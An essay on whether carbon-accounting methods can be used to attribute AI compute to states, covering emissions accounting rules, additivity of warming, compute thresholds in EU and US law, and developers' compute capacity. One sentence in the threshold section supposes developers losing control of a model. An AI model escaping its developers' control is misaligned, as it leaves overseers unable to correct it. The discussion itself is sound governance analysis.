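# Where the carbon accounting analogy fails for attributing AI compute

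## What carbon accounts and compute accounts measure

Compute is the computing power that companies, governments and researchers use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Attributing compute means assigning an amount of it to a state, as greenhouse gas accounts assign tonnes of gas to states. Some proposals for governing AI borrow the carbon method, but it is hard to apply to compute even in ordinary cases. Suppose a company with its headquarters in one country rents chips in a second country, trains an AI model on them, and sells access to the model to people in a hundred others. It is unclear which country the compute should be assigned to. The company in the first country decided what the chips would do, but the second country has the building, the power supply and the courts that could shut it down. Most of the model's users live in neither country.

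Governments already make overlapping claims of this kind. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, lists three governments that may each claim legal authority over one data centre: the government of the country where it stands, that of the country where its operator is headquartered, and that of the users whose data it stores. International law recognises a state's authority over both its territory and its own companies abroad, so legal doctrine alone does not determine which claim prevails.

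### What a national account is for

States keep greenhouse gas accounts to compare themselves with one another, to set limits and to check whether others keep their promises. The limits and checks depend on the comparison. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), part of the guidelines that the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC) writes for governments, calls for every country to use the same concepts, so that nobody counts a tonne twice or leaves one out, and a change in the figures reflects a change in emissions. One such limit is Britain's carbon budget for 2033 to 2037, which the Office for National Statistics (2025) gives as 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

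The checking happens under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the treaty in which states set their own climate targets. The *Reference Manual for the Enhanced Transparency Framework under the Paris Agreement* (2022), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), says the accounts help to show whether each country is meeting its own goal and whether all the efforts together are enough to hold warming to the agreed level. Adding the efforts together makes sense only because tonnes from different countries sum to a world total. UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* says that teams of experts review the inventories states submit, and that the latest year in an inventory may be up to two years before its submission.

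### Whose tonne is it?

Official greenhouse gas accounts assign emissions by location. A national inventory covers emissions from the country's own territory and the offshore areas under its jurisdiction, whoever owns the source. The rule has some practical exceptions. Goodwin and colleagues have countries count fuel for road vehicles where it is sold, even if drivers burn it across the border, because sales figures are usually much more accurate. No country's total includes fuel for international ships and aircraft. Our World in Data (2025) explains that states have never agreed whether a flight's emissions should belong to the country of origin or the country of destination.

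Emissions from traded goods can be attributed by location or by benefit, which carbon accountants call territorial and consumption-based accounting. Suppose a steelworks in country A emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide making girders for a builder in country B. Territorial accounting assigns both tonnes to A, while consumption-based accounting assigns them to B. To calculate consumption-based emissions for a whole economy, statisticians start with its territorial emissions, add those from producing its imports and subtract those from producing its exports, as Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* describes. This takes far more data than the territorial count. Owen (2026), in *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023*, uses tables that divide the world into 11 regions and each region's economy into 112 sectors. The total in the girder example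 is two tonnes under either method, and T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, points out that the choice of method changes how emissions are divided between countries but should not change the global total.

The UK also publishes a third total, based on residence. It covers the emissions of UK residents and UK-registered businesses anywhere in the world, so it includes a British airline's flights but not a foreign haulier's lorries on British roads. For 2022, ONS puts territorial emissions at 405 million tonnes, residence emissions at 500 million and consumption emissions at 740 million, so the highest figure exceeds the lowest by more than 80%. The UK measures its climate targets against the territorial figure. Owen suggests that binding agreements tend to use territorial accounting because of national sovereignty. The same reason may apply to compute, since a state can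 inspect a building on its own soil far more easily than one abroad.

### Chips, models and the parties around them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its weights. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. A training run is one large, coordinated computation that produces one model. During inference, chips run the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, often in many copies at once. Because the weights are only numbers, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, whichever country the chips are in.

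Large-scale training and inference both take a lot of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes thousands of specialised chips linked into a cluster, inside a large data centre that uses a great deal of power. It argues that this physical scale makes compute attractive to policymakers, because governments can find, count and withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to police.

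Each AI chip can involve three parties. The owner holds title to it, the operator runs the data centre, and the customer rents the compute and chooses the workload (the job the chip does). One firm may fill all three roles. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) divides the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centres and rent them out, and AI companies that need the capacity, and says these groups often overlap. Still, much of the compute behind the best-known models is rented. Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips towards the cloud company that owns them, so a developer's entry can be far below the compute it uses.

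### Capacity and work done

The word "compute" covers two quantities that an account has to keep apart. Capacity is a stock: the chips that a country or company has at a given moment, and the speed at which they could work. Work done is the number of operations that chips have carried out over some period. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Four figures turn capacity into work:

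work done = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. To illustrate with round numbers, take 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

A rival with 25,000 of the same chips reaches the same total in 120 days. The bigger company has four times its rival's capacity, but the two have done the same amount of work.

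Tonnes of emissions and FLOPs both measure activity that has already happened, while power stations and chips provide the capacity for it. A national emissions inventory counts the gas emitted, not the power stations. But the figures that researchers publish on national compute mostly describe capacity, so comparing "national compute" with "national emissions" often means comparing a stock with a flow.

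A common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The peak speed of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

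Laws aimed at powerful models tend to set a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty or closer scrutiny applies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of a 2025 American export rule that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, slightly below the total in the calculation above. What such a total should include is less settled than that calculation might imply. The paper recommends that developers count discarded versions of a model and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs went into the new one, because a narrower count would be easier to game. It would, however, let them leave out compute that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers. Carbon accounts have no such exemption for good purposes, so a tonne from a hospital's boiler counts the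 same as a tonne from a casino's. If purpose decides what goes into a compute total, that total is no longer a plain physical quantity.

### Three rules for assigning compute

Attribution by location assigns compute to the state where the chips are. Attribution by benefit assigns it to the states whose people use its output. Attribution by control assigns it to the state of the actor that decides how to use it. Carbon accounting has no exact counterpart to control. The residence account comes nearest, but it depends on where a person lives or a business is registered, while control depends on who decides how to use the compute. That may be a customer who neither owns the chips nor runs the building that houses them.

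| Rule | Nearest carbon account | UK total for 2022 (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Who receives the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Territorial | 405 | The state where the chips stand |
| Control | Residence | 500 | The state of the actor that decides how to use the chips |
| Benefit | Consumption-based | 740 | The states whose people use the results |

Carbon is an appealing model for compute because both are physical quantities that are already routinely measured. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph notes that compute is "metered, logged and billed", with cloud providers tracking each chip's use by the hour, and proposes tradable permits for the largest training runs.

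Carbon emissions and compute are both spread very unevenly between states, so an agreement among a few states might cover much of the world's total. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide for the year, 32% of it from China. The Synergy Research Group, cited by Richardson and colleagues, estimates that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a census of chips in public clouds found many regions with little or no AI compute.

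Christoph warns, however, that "compute is not harm." A tonne of carbon comes close to being the harm itself, and the case against copying the carbon method starts from that difference.

### The argument for counting by control

The case turns on whether a harm is additive. A harm is additive when the harm of a total equals the sum of the harms of its parts, however one divides the total. The argument then runs as follows:

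1. Greenhouse gases add up, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it enters the air. A state's share of the world's tonnes is therefore a fair guide to its share of the harm.
2. The risk from compute depends on concentration, meaning how much of it one actor can bring to bear on one task, and on who controls it. Equal totals can carry very different risks.
3. Compute is dual-use: the same chips serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, so the number of chips or FLOP does not reveal how much of the total is dangerous.
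4. Compute moves fast. A customer can rent chips in another country without shipping anything, and a copy of a model's weights can cross a border in a file.
5. Therefore states should count compute by control, and assign it to the state whose actors decide how to use it.

The first four steps are claims about how gases and chips behave. The last is a claim about how to keep accounts, and it follows from them only with a further premise, roughly that an account should assign each unit to the state whose actors determine the risk. Carbon accounting practice gives some reason to doubt that premise. The owner of a steelworks has a large say in how much gas it emits, but official inventories assign every tonne to the country where the steelworks stands. Someone who favors assigning compute by control can reply that this matters little for carbon, because a tonne does the same harm no matter whose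 it is, whereas the risk from compute depends partly on who the actor is.

That reply has some force, but it shows only that an account that ignores control is incomplete. A state could record who controls the chips on its territory and still count them by location. The speed at which compute moves doesn't clearly favour counting by control either. Rented workloads and copied weights move quickly, but the chips mostly stay in their racks, so a count by location may be more stable than a count by control.

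## Why a tonne of greenhouse gas counts the same wherever it is emitted

Almost all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels enters the air in the northern hemisphere, yet the air over Antarctica holds nearly as much of the gas as the air further north, because winds mix it around the world. New carbon dioxide takes about a year to spread into the southern hemisphere, according to *Measuring & Analyzing Greenhouse Gases*, a guide from the US agency NOAA. Long-lived greenhouse gases persist for anything from a decade to centuries or more (IPCC, 2007), which gives the winds ample time to mix them. Within a year or two, carbon dioxide from a Polish power station and from a Brazilian one is part of the same mixture, and nearly all the warming it will cause is still to come.

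Oceans and land plants absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit from fossil fuels. They absorb it from air in which every country's emissions are mixed, so no country can claim that its own emissions were the ones absorbed.

### Warming follows the running total

Mixing explains why place does not matter. Tonnes are also easy to add up, because the warming that carbon dioxide causes is close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted:

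warming = k × total CO2 emitted

Climate scientists call the constant k the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) gives a best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and a likely range of 0.27 °C to 0.63 °C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. As a rough check, people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, and multiplying that by the best estimate gives 1.08 °C, close to the IPCC's own figure of 1.07 °C for warming up to the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because the IPCC's figure also includes warming from other gases and cooling from polluting particles, which happen to have roughly offset each other.

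Warming is approximately proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Extra carbon dioxide traps less additional heat when the air already holds a lot of it, which on its own would make later tonnes less harmful than earlier ones. But the oceans and land also become less able to absorb carbon dioxide, so a larger part of each later tonne stays in the air. A given pulse of carbon dioxide therefore causes about the same warming whatever everyone else has emitted before it. Scientists still disagree about the fuller explanation, though their models consistently show the proportionality.

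A newer estimate of k, from Jiang, Shi and Raftery's *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), is higher, at 0.58 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a 90% interval of 0.37 °C to 0.79 °C. They used 37 climate models and gave more weight to those that best matched the temperatures observed from 2016 to 2024, but nine years is a short record for weighting models. Their method also relates total temperature to carbon dioxide alone, so the estimate may include some warming that came from other gases or from cleaner air. Forster, Walsh and colleagues still use 0.45 °C in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, and the calculations below use the same value.

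### What "additive" means for carbon

Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45 °C of warming, so a country that emits a billion tonnes adds a thousandth of that, or 0.00045 °C. If a hundred countries emit ten million tonnes each, each adds 0.0000045 °C, and together they also add 0.00045 °C. Warming is additive, meaning that the total is the same however the billion tonnes are divided among countries.

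A country's share of the warming is then simple to work out:

country's share = (k × its emissions) ÷ (k × world emissions) = its emissions ÷ world emissions

A country with 5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions causes 5% of the resulting warming, however much warming each tonne causes. The warming per tonne, k, cancels when the country's warming is divided by the total. Nobody knows k very precisely, and the top of the IPCC's likely range is more than twice the bottom, but the country's share is the same for any value in that range.

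The same proportionality lets scientists calculate a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. For a limit of 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues subtract the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming in the decade to 2025 and another 0.10 °C that they expect from other pollutants. Dividing the remaining 0.16 °C by k gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. Much of this has since been emitted, and Forster and colleagues put the budget from the start of 2026 at 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying under the limit. That is a little over three years of emissions at the current rate. The calculation doesn't require knowing how much each country emits.

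Economists usually assume, however, that damage rises faster than temperature, so the second degree of warming does more damage than the first. In the economic model of *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (2024), two sources of emissions affect the temperature only through their sum, but damage is a curved function of temperature, so it is not strictly additive. If damage grew with the square of warming, two countries that each caused 1 °C would together do four units of damage, although each alone would have done one.

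For the amounts that appear in annual accounts, the curve hardly matters. Human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025. Still assuming that damage grows with the square of warming, suppose we calculate the damage from an extra billion tonnes as a hundred separate lots of ten million, each starting from 1.37 °C. The total differs by less than 0.02% from the damage calculated for the billion tonnes all at once. The curve does matter over a century of emissions, and someone might argue that the tonnes from a country that industrialised late did more damage because they entered an already warmer world. That argument is about when the country emitted them, and two tonnes from the same year would still count equally, whoever emitted them.

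### Converting other gases into carbon dioxide

National totals include methane, nitrous oxide and several fluorinated gases as well as carbon dioxide. To add them up in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, accountants multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential. This is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Wikipedia's *Greenhouse gas* gives methane a factor of 27.9 over 100 years and 81.2 over 20 years. The 20-year figure is higher because methane does most of its warming early.

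The choice of period can change which of two countries has the higher emissions total. Suppose country X emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, while country Y emits 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and no methane. Over 100 years, X's total is 77.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly below Y's 80 million. Over 20 years, X's total is 131.2 million, far above Y's.

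The factors also change as the science improves. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, fixed the factors that the IPCC had published in 1996. Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* counts four revisions since then, the latest in 2021, and NOAA's guide still uses an older value of 25 for methane. *AR6 updates to RF by GHGs and aerosols* (Farago, McBride and colleagues, 2025) describes how the IPCC's 2021 formulas account for the sunlight that methane absorbs and for the overlap between the wavelengths that carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide absorb. Under the Paris Agreement, states must use the 100-year factors from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report or a later agreed set, according to UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022). A common set keeps the totals comparable, but governments had to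 agree on it. Carbon resembles compute in this respect, since an H100-equivalent is also an exchange rate between unlike things that is set by convention.

Forster and colleagues put world emissions in 2024 at 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About three-quarters of that was carbon dioxide itself, which needs no conversion. Methane made up 9.3 billion tonnes, or 16%. Switching only methane to the 20-year factor would raise its share to about 36%.

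### Where the rule fails

Warming from methane isn't simply proportional to total emissions, because the gas doesn't last. NOAA gives its average time in the air as 9 years, and Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* gives about 12. With a 12-year lifetime, only about 5% of a tonne is left after 36 years. The warming from methane therefore depends mostly on recent emissions, whereas the warming from carbon dioxide depends on the running total. But even 9 years is much longer than the year or so that mixing takes, so the place of emission still makes almost no difference. An accurate methane account would need dates as well as amounts, but not a record of who released the gas or why, so methane weakens the contrast with compute only a little.

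Aerosols are a more serious exception. They are fine particles, such as the sulphates that form from the smoke of coal-fired power stations, and on balance they cool the planet. Rain and gravity remove them within days or weeks, before they can spread evenly, so their effects depend on where they enter the air. Forster and colleagues cite research that attributes a decline in summer monsoon rain over northern hemisphere land between 1901 and 2014 mainly to aerosols from human activity. The size of the cooling is also uncertain. Farago and colleagues report the IPCC's best estimate for 2019 as 1.1 watts per square metre, with a range from 0.4 to 1.7.

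Aircraft raise a similar problem. Burning a tonne of jet fuel releases the same amount of carbon dioxide on any route, but the plane may also leave a contrail, a trail of ice cloud that can trap heat and persists only where the air is cold and humid enough. Two flights that burn the same amount of fuel can therefore warm the planet by different amounts. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024), which estimates the warming associated with investment portfolios, uses a climate model that treats contrails separately from carbon dioxide because the proportional rule applies only to carbon dioxide.

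Aerosols and contrails come closest to what critics of the carbon analogy say about compute, because the effect of a unit depends on its circumstances. They don't undermine the rule for greenhouse gases, because national greenhouse gas totals leave them out. The effect of a sulphate particle or a contrail depends on where it forms, so if these pollutants suggest any way of assigning responsibility, it is by location rather than by control.

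Even for carbon dioxide, warming is not exactly proportional to total emissions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* notes that the warming per tonne varies slightly with the speed of emissions. According to *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026), the proportionality may fail altogether at much higher temperatures, with more warming than the rule predicts. The IPCC also sees little evidence that the rule works in reverse once the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits, and Forster and colleagues report that in some models large removals do not simply undo the warming. These limits are problems for forecasting, but they matter less for attribution, because the extra warming would depend on the world total and on timing, and splitting the same emissions among more countries would not reduce it.

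Finally, the damage from warming is very uneven. At 1.5 °C, the IPCC projects more frequent or severe agricultural and ecological droughts in a few regions of every inhabited continent except Asia, and heavier rain and floods across most regions of Africa and Asia. Some places also warm faster than others, but *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) describes how each region's warming is roughly proportional to the world's cumulative emissions. If a region warms at twice the global average, a billion tonnes adds about 0.0009 °C there, wherever the gas was emitted. A country responsible for a tenth of all carbon dioxide emissions has thus caused about a tenth of the resulting warming in both the Arctic and the Sahel. Uneven damage is a strong reason to compensate the places that suffer most, but it doesn't weaken the contrast with compute, which concerns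 the causes of harm.

### Moving a tonne between accounts

Because tonnes are interchangeable, states can reassign them without making the accounts wrong. For example, country A might emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 30 million of them from making goods for people in country B. Country B might emit 50 million tonnes, all for its own people.

| Rule | Country A (million tonnes) | Country B (million tonnes) | Total (million tonnes) | Warming from the total |
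|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.0000675 °C |
| Benefit | 70 | 80 | 150 | 0.0000675 °C |

Country A's share falls from 67% to 47% when the rule changes, and the two governments may well disagree about which figure is fair, but both are accurate. Activity on A's territory causes 67% of this warming, and supplying A's people causes 47% of it. The 30 million tonnes do the same harm whichever country is held responsible for them. These are shares of the warming added by one year's emissions, so calculating a country's share of the warming to date would require doing the same sum over all its past emissions.

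For this to work, countries have to agree on what to count, and they don't fully agree with climate scientists. Forster and colleagues report that national inventories for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 10.6 billion less than their own estimate of world emissions. Forests account for most of the gap. When trees on managed land grow faster because the air contains more carbon dioxide, national inventories credit the country with the carbon the trees absorb, while the scientists' estimate treats much of that growth as part of the natural carbon sink. A country with large managed forests can therefore report a smaller share of the harm than it would under the scientists' definition, whichever rule assigns the tonnes.

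Because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, scientists can check reported global emissions against measurements of the air. Sulphur hexafluoride, which electrical companies use to prevent sparks, lasts for about 3,000 years, so the rate at which it builds up shows how much the whole world is emitting. NOAA found it building up faster than governments' reports implied.

Carbon can be counted by control as accurately as by location or benefit. If states assigned every tonne from a steelworks to the home country of the company that runs it, the national totals would still add up to the world total, and each would still measure a share of the harm. States can therefore choose a rule for other reasons, such as what their inspectors can reach, without measuring the warming less accurately. They could do the same with compute only if equal amounts of it carried equal risks.

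## Why the same total of compute can carry different risks

Suppose a developer in one country uses 10^27 FLOP on a single training run and gets one very capable model. In another country, a hundred developers use 10^25 FLOP each and get a hundred weaker models. Both national accounts show 10^27 FLOP. Equal totals of carbon dioxide would cause equal warming. But the large run may produce a model that can find serious flaws in the software of banks and hospitals, while none of the smaller models can, and nobody has a simple way to combine the hundred into one as capable as the large model.

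Scaling laws are regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall as its developer trains it with more compute, along with more data and more weights. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more capable models tend to carry more risk because many of their abilities are dual-use and because people rely on them more heavily. The compute in a scaling law is the compute used to train one model, and a hundred small models trained separately on similar data mostly learn the same things.

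### An illustrative threshold model

A toy model makes the contrast with carbon exact. Assume that a model becomes dangerous once its training run reaches a threshold T of 10^26 FLOP. The number is for illustration only, and so is the formula. The risk r from a run of C FLOP is then:

r(C) = 0 if C is below T

r(C) = 1 if C is T or more

total risk = r(C₁) + r(C₂) + r(C₃) + …

Warming from carbon dioxide is a constant times the total tonnes, so applying the formula to the total gives the same result as applying it to each emission and adding up the results. With compute, the order matters. The hundred small runs add up to 10^27 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so applying the formula to the total gives a risk of 1. Applying it to each run separately gives 0 every time, so the risks add up to 0.

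This step formula assigns a model far above the threshold the same risk as one just above it. Under a rising formula, risk grows with the excess, so r(C) = C/T − 1 for any run above T. The table applies both formulas to 10^27 FLOP.

| How developers divide 10^27 FLOP | Plain total (units of 10^26 FLOP) | Risk, step formula | Risk, rising formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^27 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
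| Five runs of 2 × 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A hundred runs of 10^25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same total compute, and both formulas assign no risk to the hundred small runs. They disagree about whether one giant model is worse than five large ones. Five could be worse because five developers might each make a mistake or lose control of a model. The giant could be worse if it can do things the five cannot. Nobody has measured how risk actually depends on compute, so it would be wrong to conclude that concentrating compute always adds risk. It adds risk when it pushes a run over a threshold that smaller runs would not have reached.

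### Sudden jumps and steep slopes

The toy model depends on risk rising sharply at some level of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives an example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Small early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Researchers have seen similar jumps on other tasks at different amounts of compute.

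Some researchers think these jumps come from the scoring. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show no progress for a long time and then a sudden success, even if the model has been improving steadily. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

A calculation suggests that both sides can be right. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the task about 3% of the time (0.7^10). At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time, so gradual improvement at each step raises the chance of success about twentyfold. Breaking into a well-defended computer network is plausibly a task of this kind. The case against adding up compute can therefore hold without a true jump in ability, as long as the chance of success rises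 steeply relative to the differences in compute between runs.

The critics' point weakens the case for a single threshold. If each ability improves on its own curve, T for writing malicious software may be far from T for designing a pathogen, and a legislator who picks one number is using it to cover a range of thresholds.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several legislatures have picked a number anyway. In each case, crossing it triggers duties for the developer.

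| Jurisdiction | Training compute | What crossing the threshold triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency, a safety framework, incident reports | Enacted in 2025 |
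| New York | 10^26 FLOP | A public transparency report for each new model; heavier duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Public safety practices, incident reports, independent audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be one of the most advanced models, and so to pose "systemic risk", unless its provider can show otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Because developers plan large runs in advance, they may have to do this before training ends. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but promising to add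 safeguards won't exempt it. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

To enforce these rules, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It is less clear how long the 10^25 FLOP threshold will last. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the Commission can change it without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.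 By April, though, the Commission had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

In 2023, US President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations by executive order, which President Trump revoked when he returned to office. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same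 day, and Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits are required from 2028 (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

The state laws may not survive in their current form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition, and a draft bill in Congress would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

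A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. This tenfold gap shows how little agreement there is about where danger begins. The choice of threshold also affects how many developers the rules cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP so far, but about 30 are projected to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

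These laws apply regardless of where the chips are. They place the duty on the developer, who controls the run, but a government gains authority over that developer because people in its territory can use the model. Crowell & Moring point out that this covers practically every major developer in the world. The laws therefore combine two criteria, control and something close to benefit.

### How well compute tracks risk

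Heim and Koessler defend compute as a regulatory measure mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but no one can run them before the model exists.

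Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that risk depends mostly on how people use a model. They say a small car driven at 90 miles an hour by an inexperienced teenager is more dangerous than a large pickup truck driven slowly through town by a careful driver. Similarly, a small model that helps make medical decisions may do more harm than a large one that never leaves the laboratory. Bias, false answers and disinformation arise in models far below any legal compute threshold. Frazier and Reddie also fear that thresholds will push developers to move their computing to countries with laxer rules.

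Much of this disagreement is about which harms matter most. Frazier and Reddie are persuasive about everyday harms, which depend on the setting in which a model is used and don't require an exceptional model. Their argument is weaker for abilities that only the most capable models have, and they accept that compute may be a rough guide there. They would also keep thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny. This is close to the position of Heim and Koessler, who call compute an "initial filter" and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

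A carbon-style account would rely on compute as a measure of risk more than either side thinks is justified. A compute filter can be useful even if it often flags harmless models, because those models are then evaluated. No evaluation follows a national account, so the total itself has to represent the risk. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that can only transcribe speech. Even if a developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, ten times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, it would not count as one. A national total would still include all 10^24 FLOP.

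### One run, or everything an actor can direct

The toy model uses the training run as its unit, as the legal thresholds mostly do. But final training runs use a small part of leading developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

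The scale of the difference is easy to estimate. Epoch AI's median figure for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, and the European Commission uses a rated speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second for an H100. At 40% utilisation, a year's work would be:

1,743,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP

A final run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than 5% of that. If OpenAI could put all its chips on one run, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days and 10^27 in about 17. These figures are rough because inference usually gets less out of the chips than training does, and Epoch AI's estimate ranges from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Still, they show that a developer's capacity far exceeds any single run.

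There are good reasons to count all the compute that one actor can direct. Chips that serve customers this month can train a model next month, so today's largest run is a poor guide to what the actor could build. Compute used for experiments also matters, because researchers learn from them how to make the final run succeed. Once a model exists, its developer's inference capacity limits how many copies the developer can run.

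An actor with a lot of compute may never build a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, about half of Meta's compute went to systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see. Counting those chips would overstate Meta's ability to train advanced models, unless Meta would switch them to that work. An actor's total compute measures only its potential, so a record of runs is needed to show what it has done.

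Regulators have to choose how much of the activity around a training run to count. The Commission tells providers to include the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But providers can leave out failed experiments and research that helps only by teaching people better methods. They can also leave out the training of a "teacher" model, which Casper and colleagues would count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million excluded the cost of the stronger model that taught it.

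They also suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers, or families of related models, because two models can differ by only a little extra training. New York and California already do this in part. Their laws apply based on the size of a training run, but both put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The compute used in a single training run seems the better measure for catastrophic misuse of a model, because the danger depends on what that model can do. A company's total compute is more informative about how fast it can develop its next model or how many copies it can run. A regulator who worries about both needs to know the compute for each run and the company's total.

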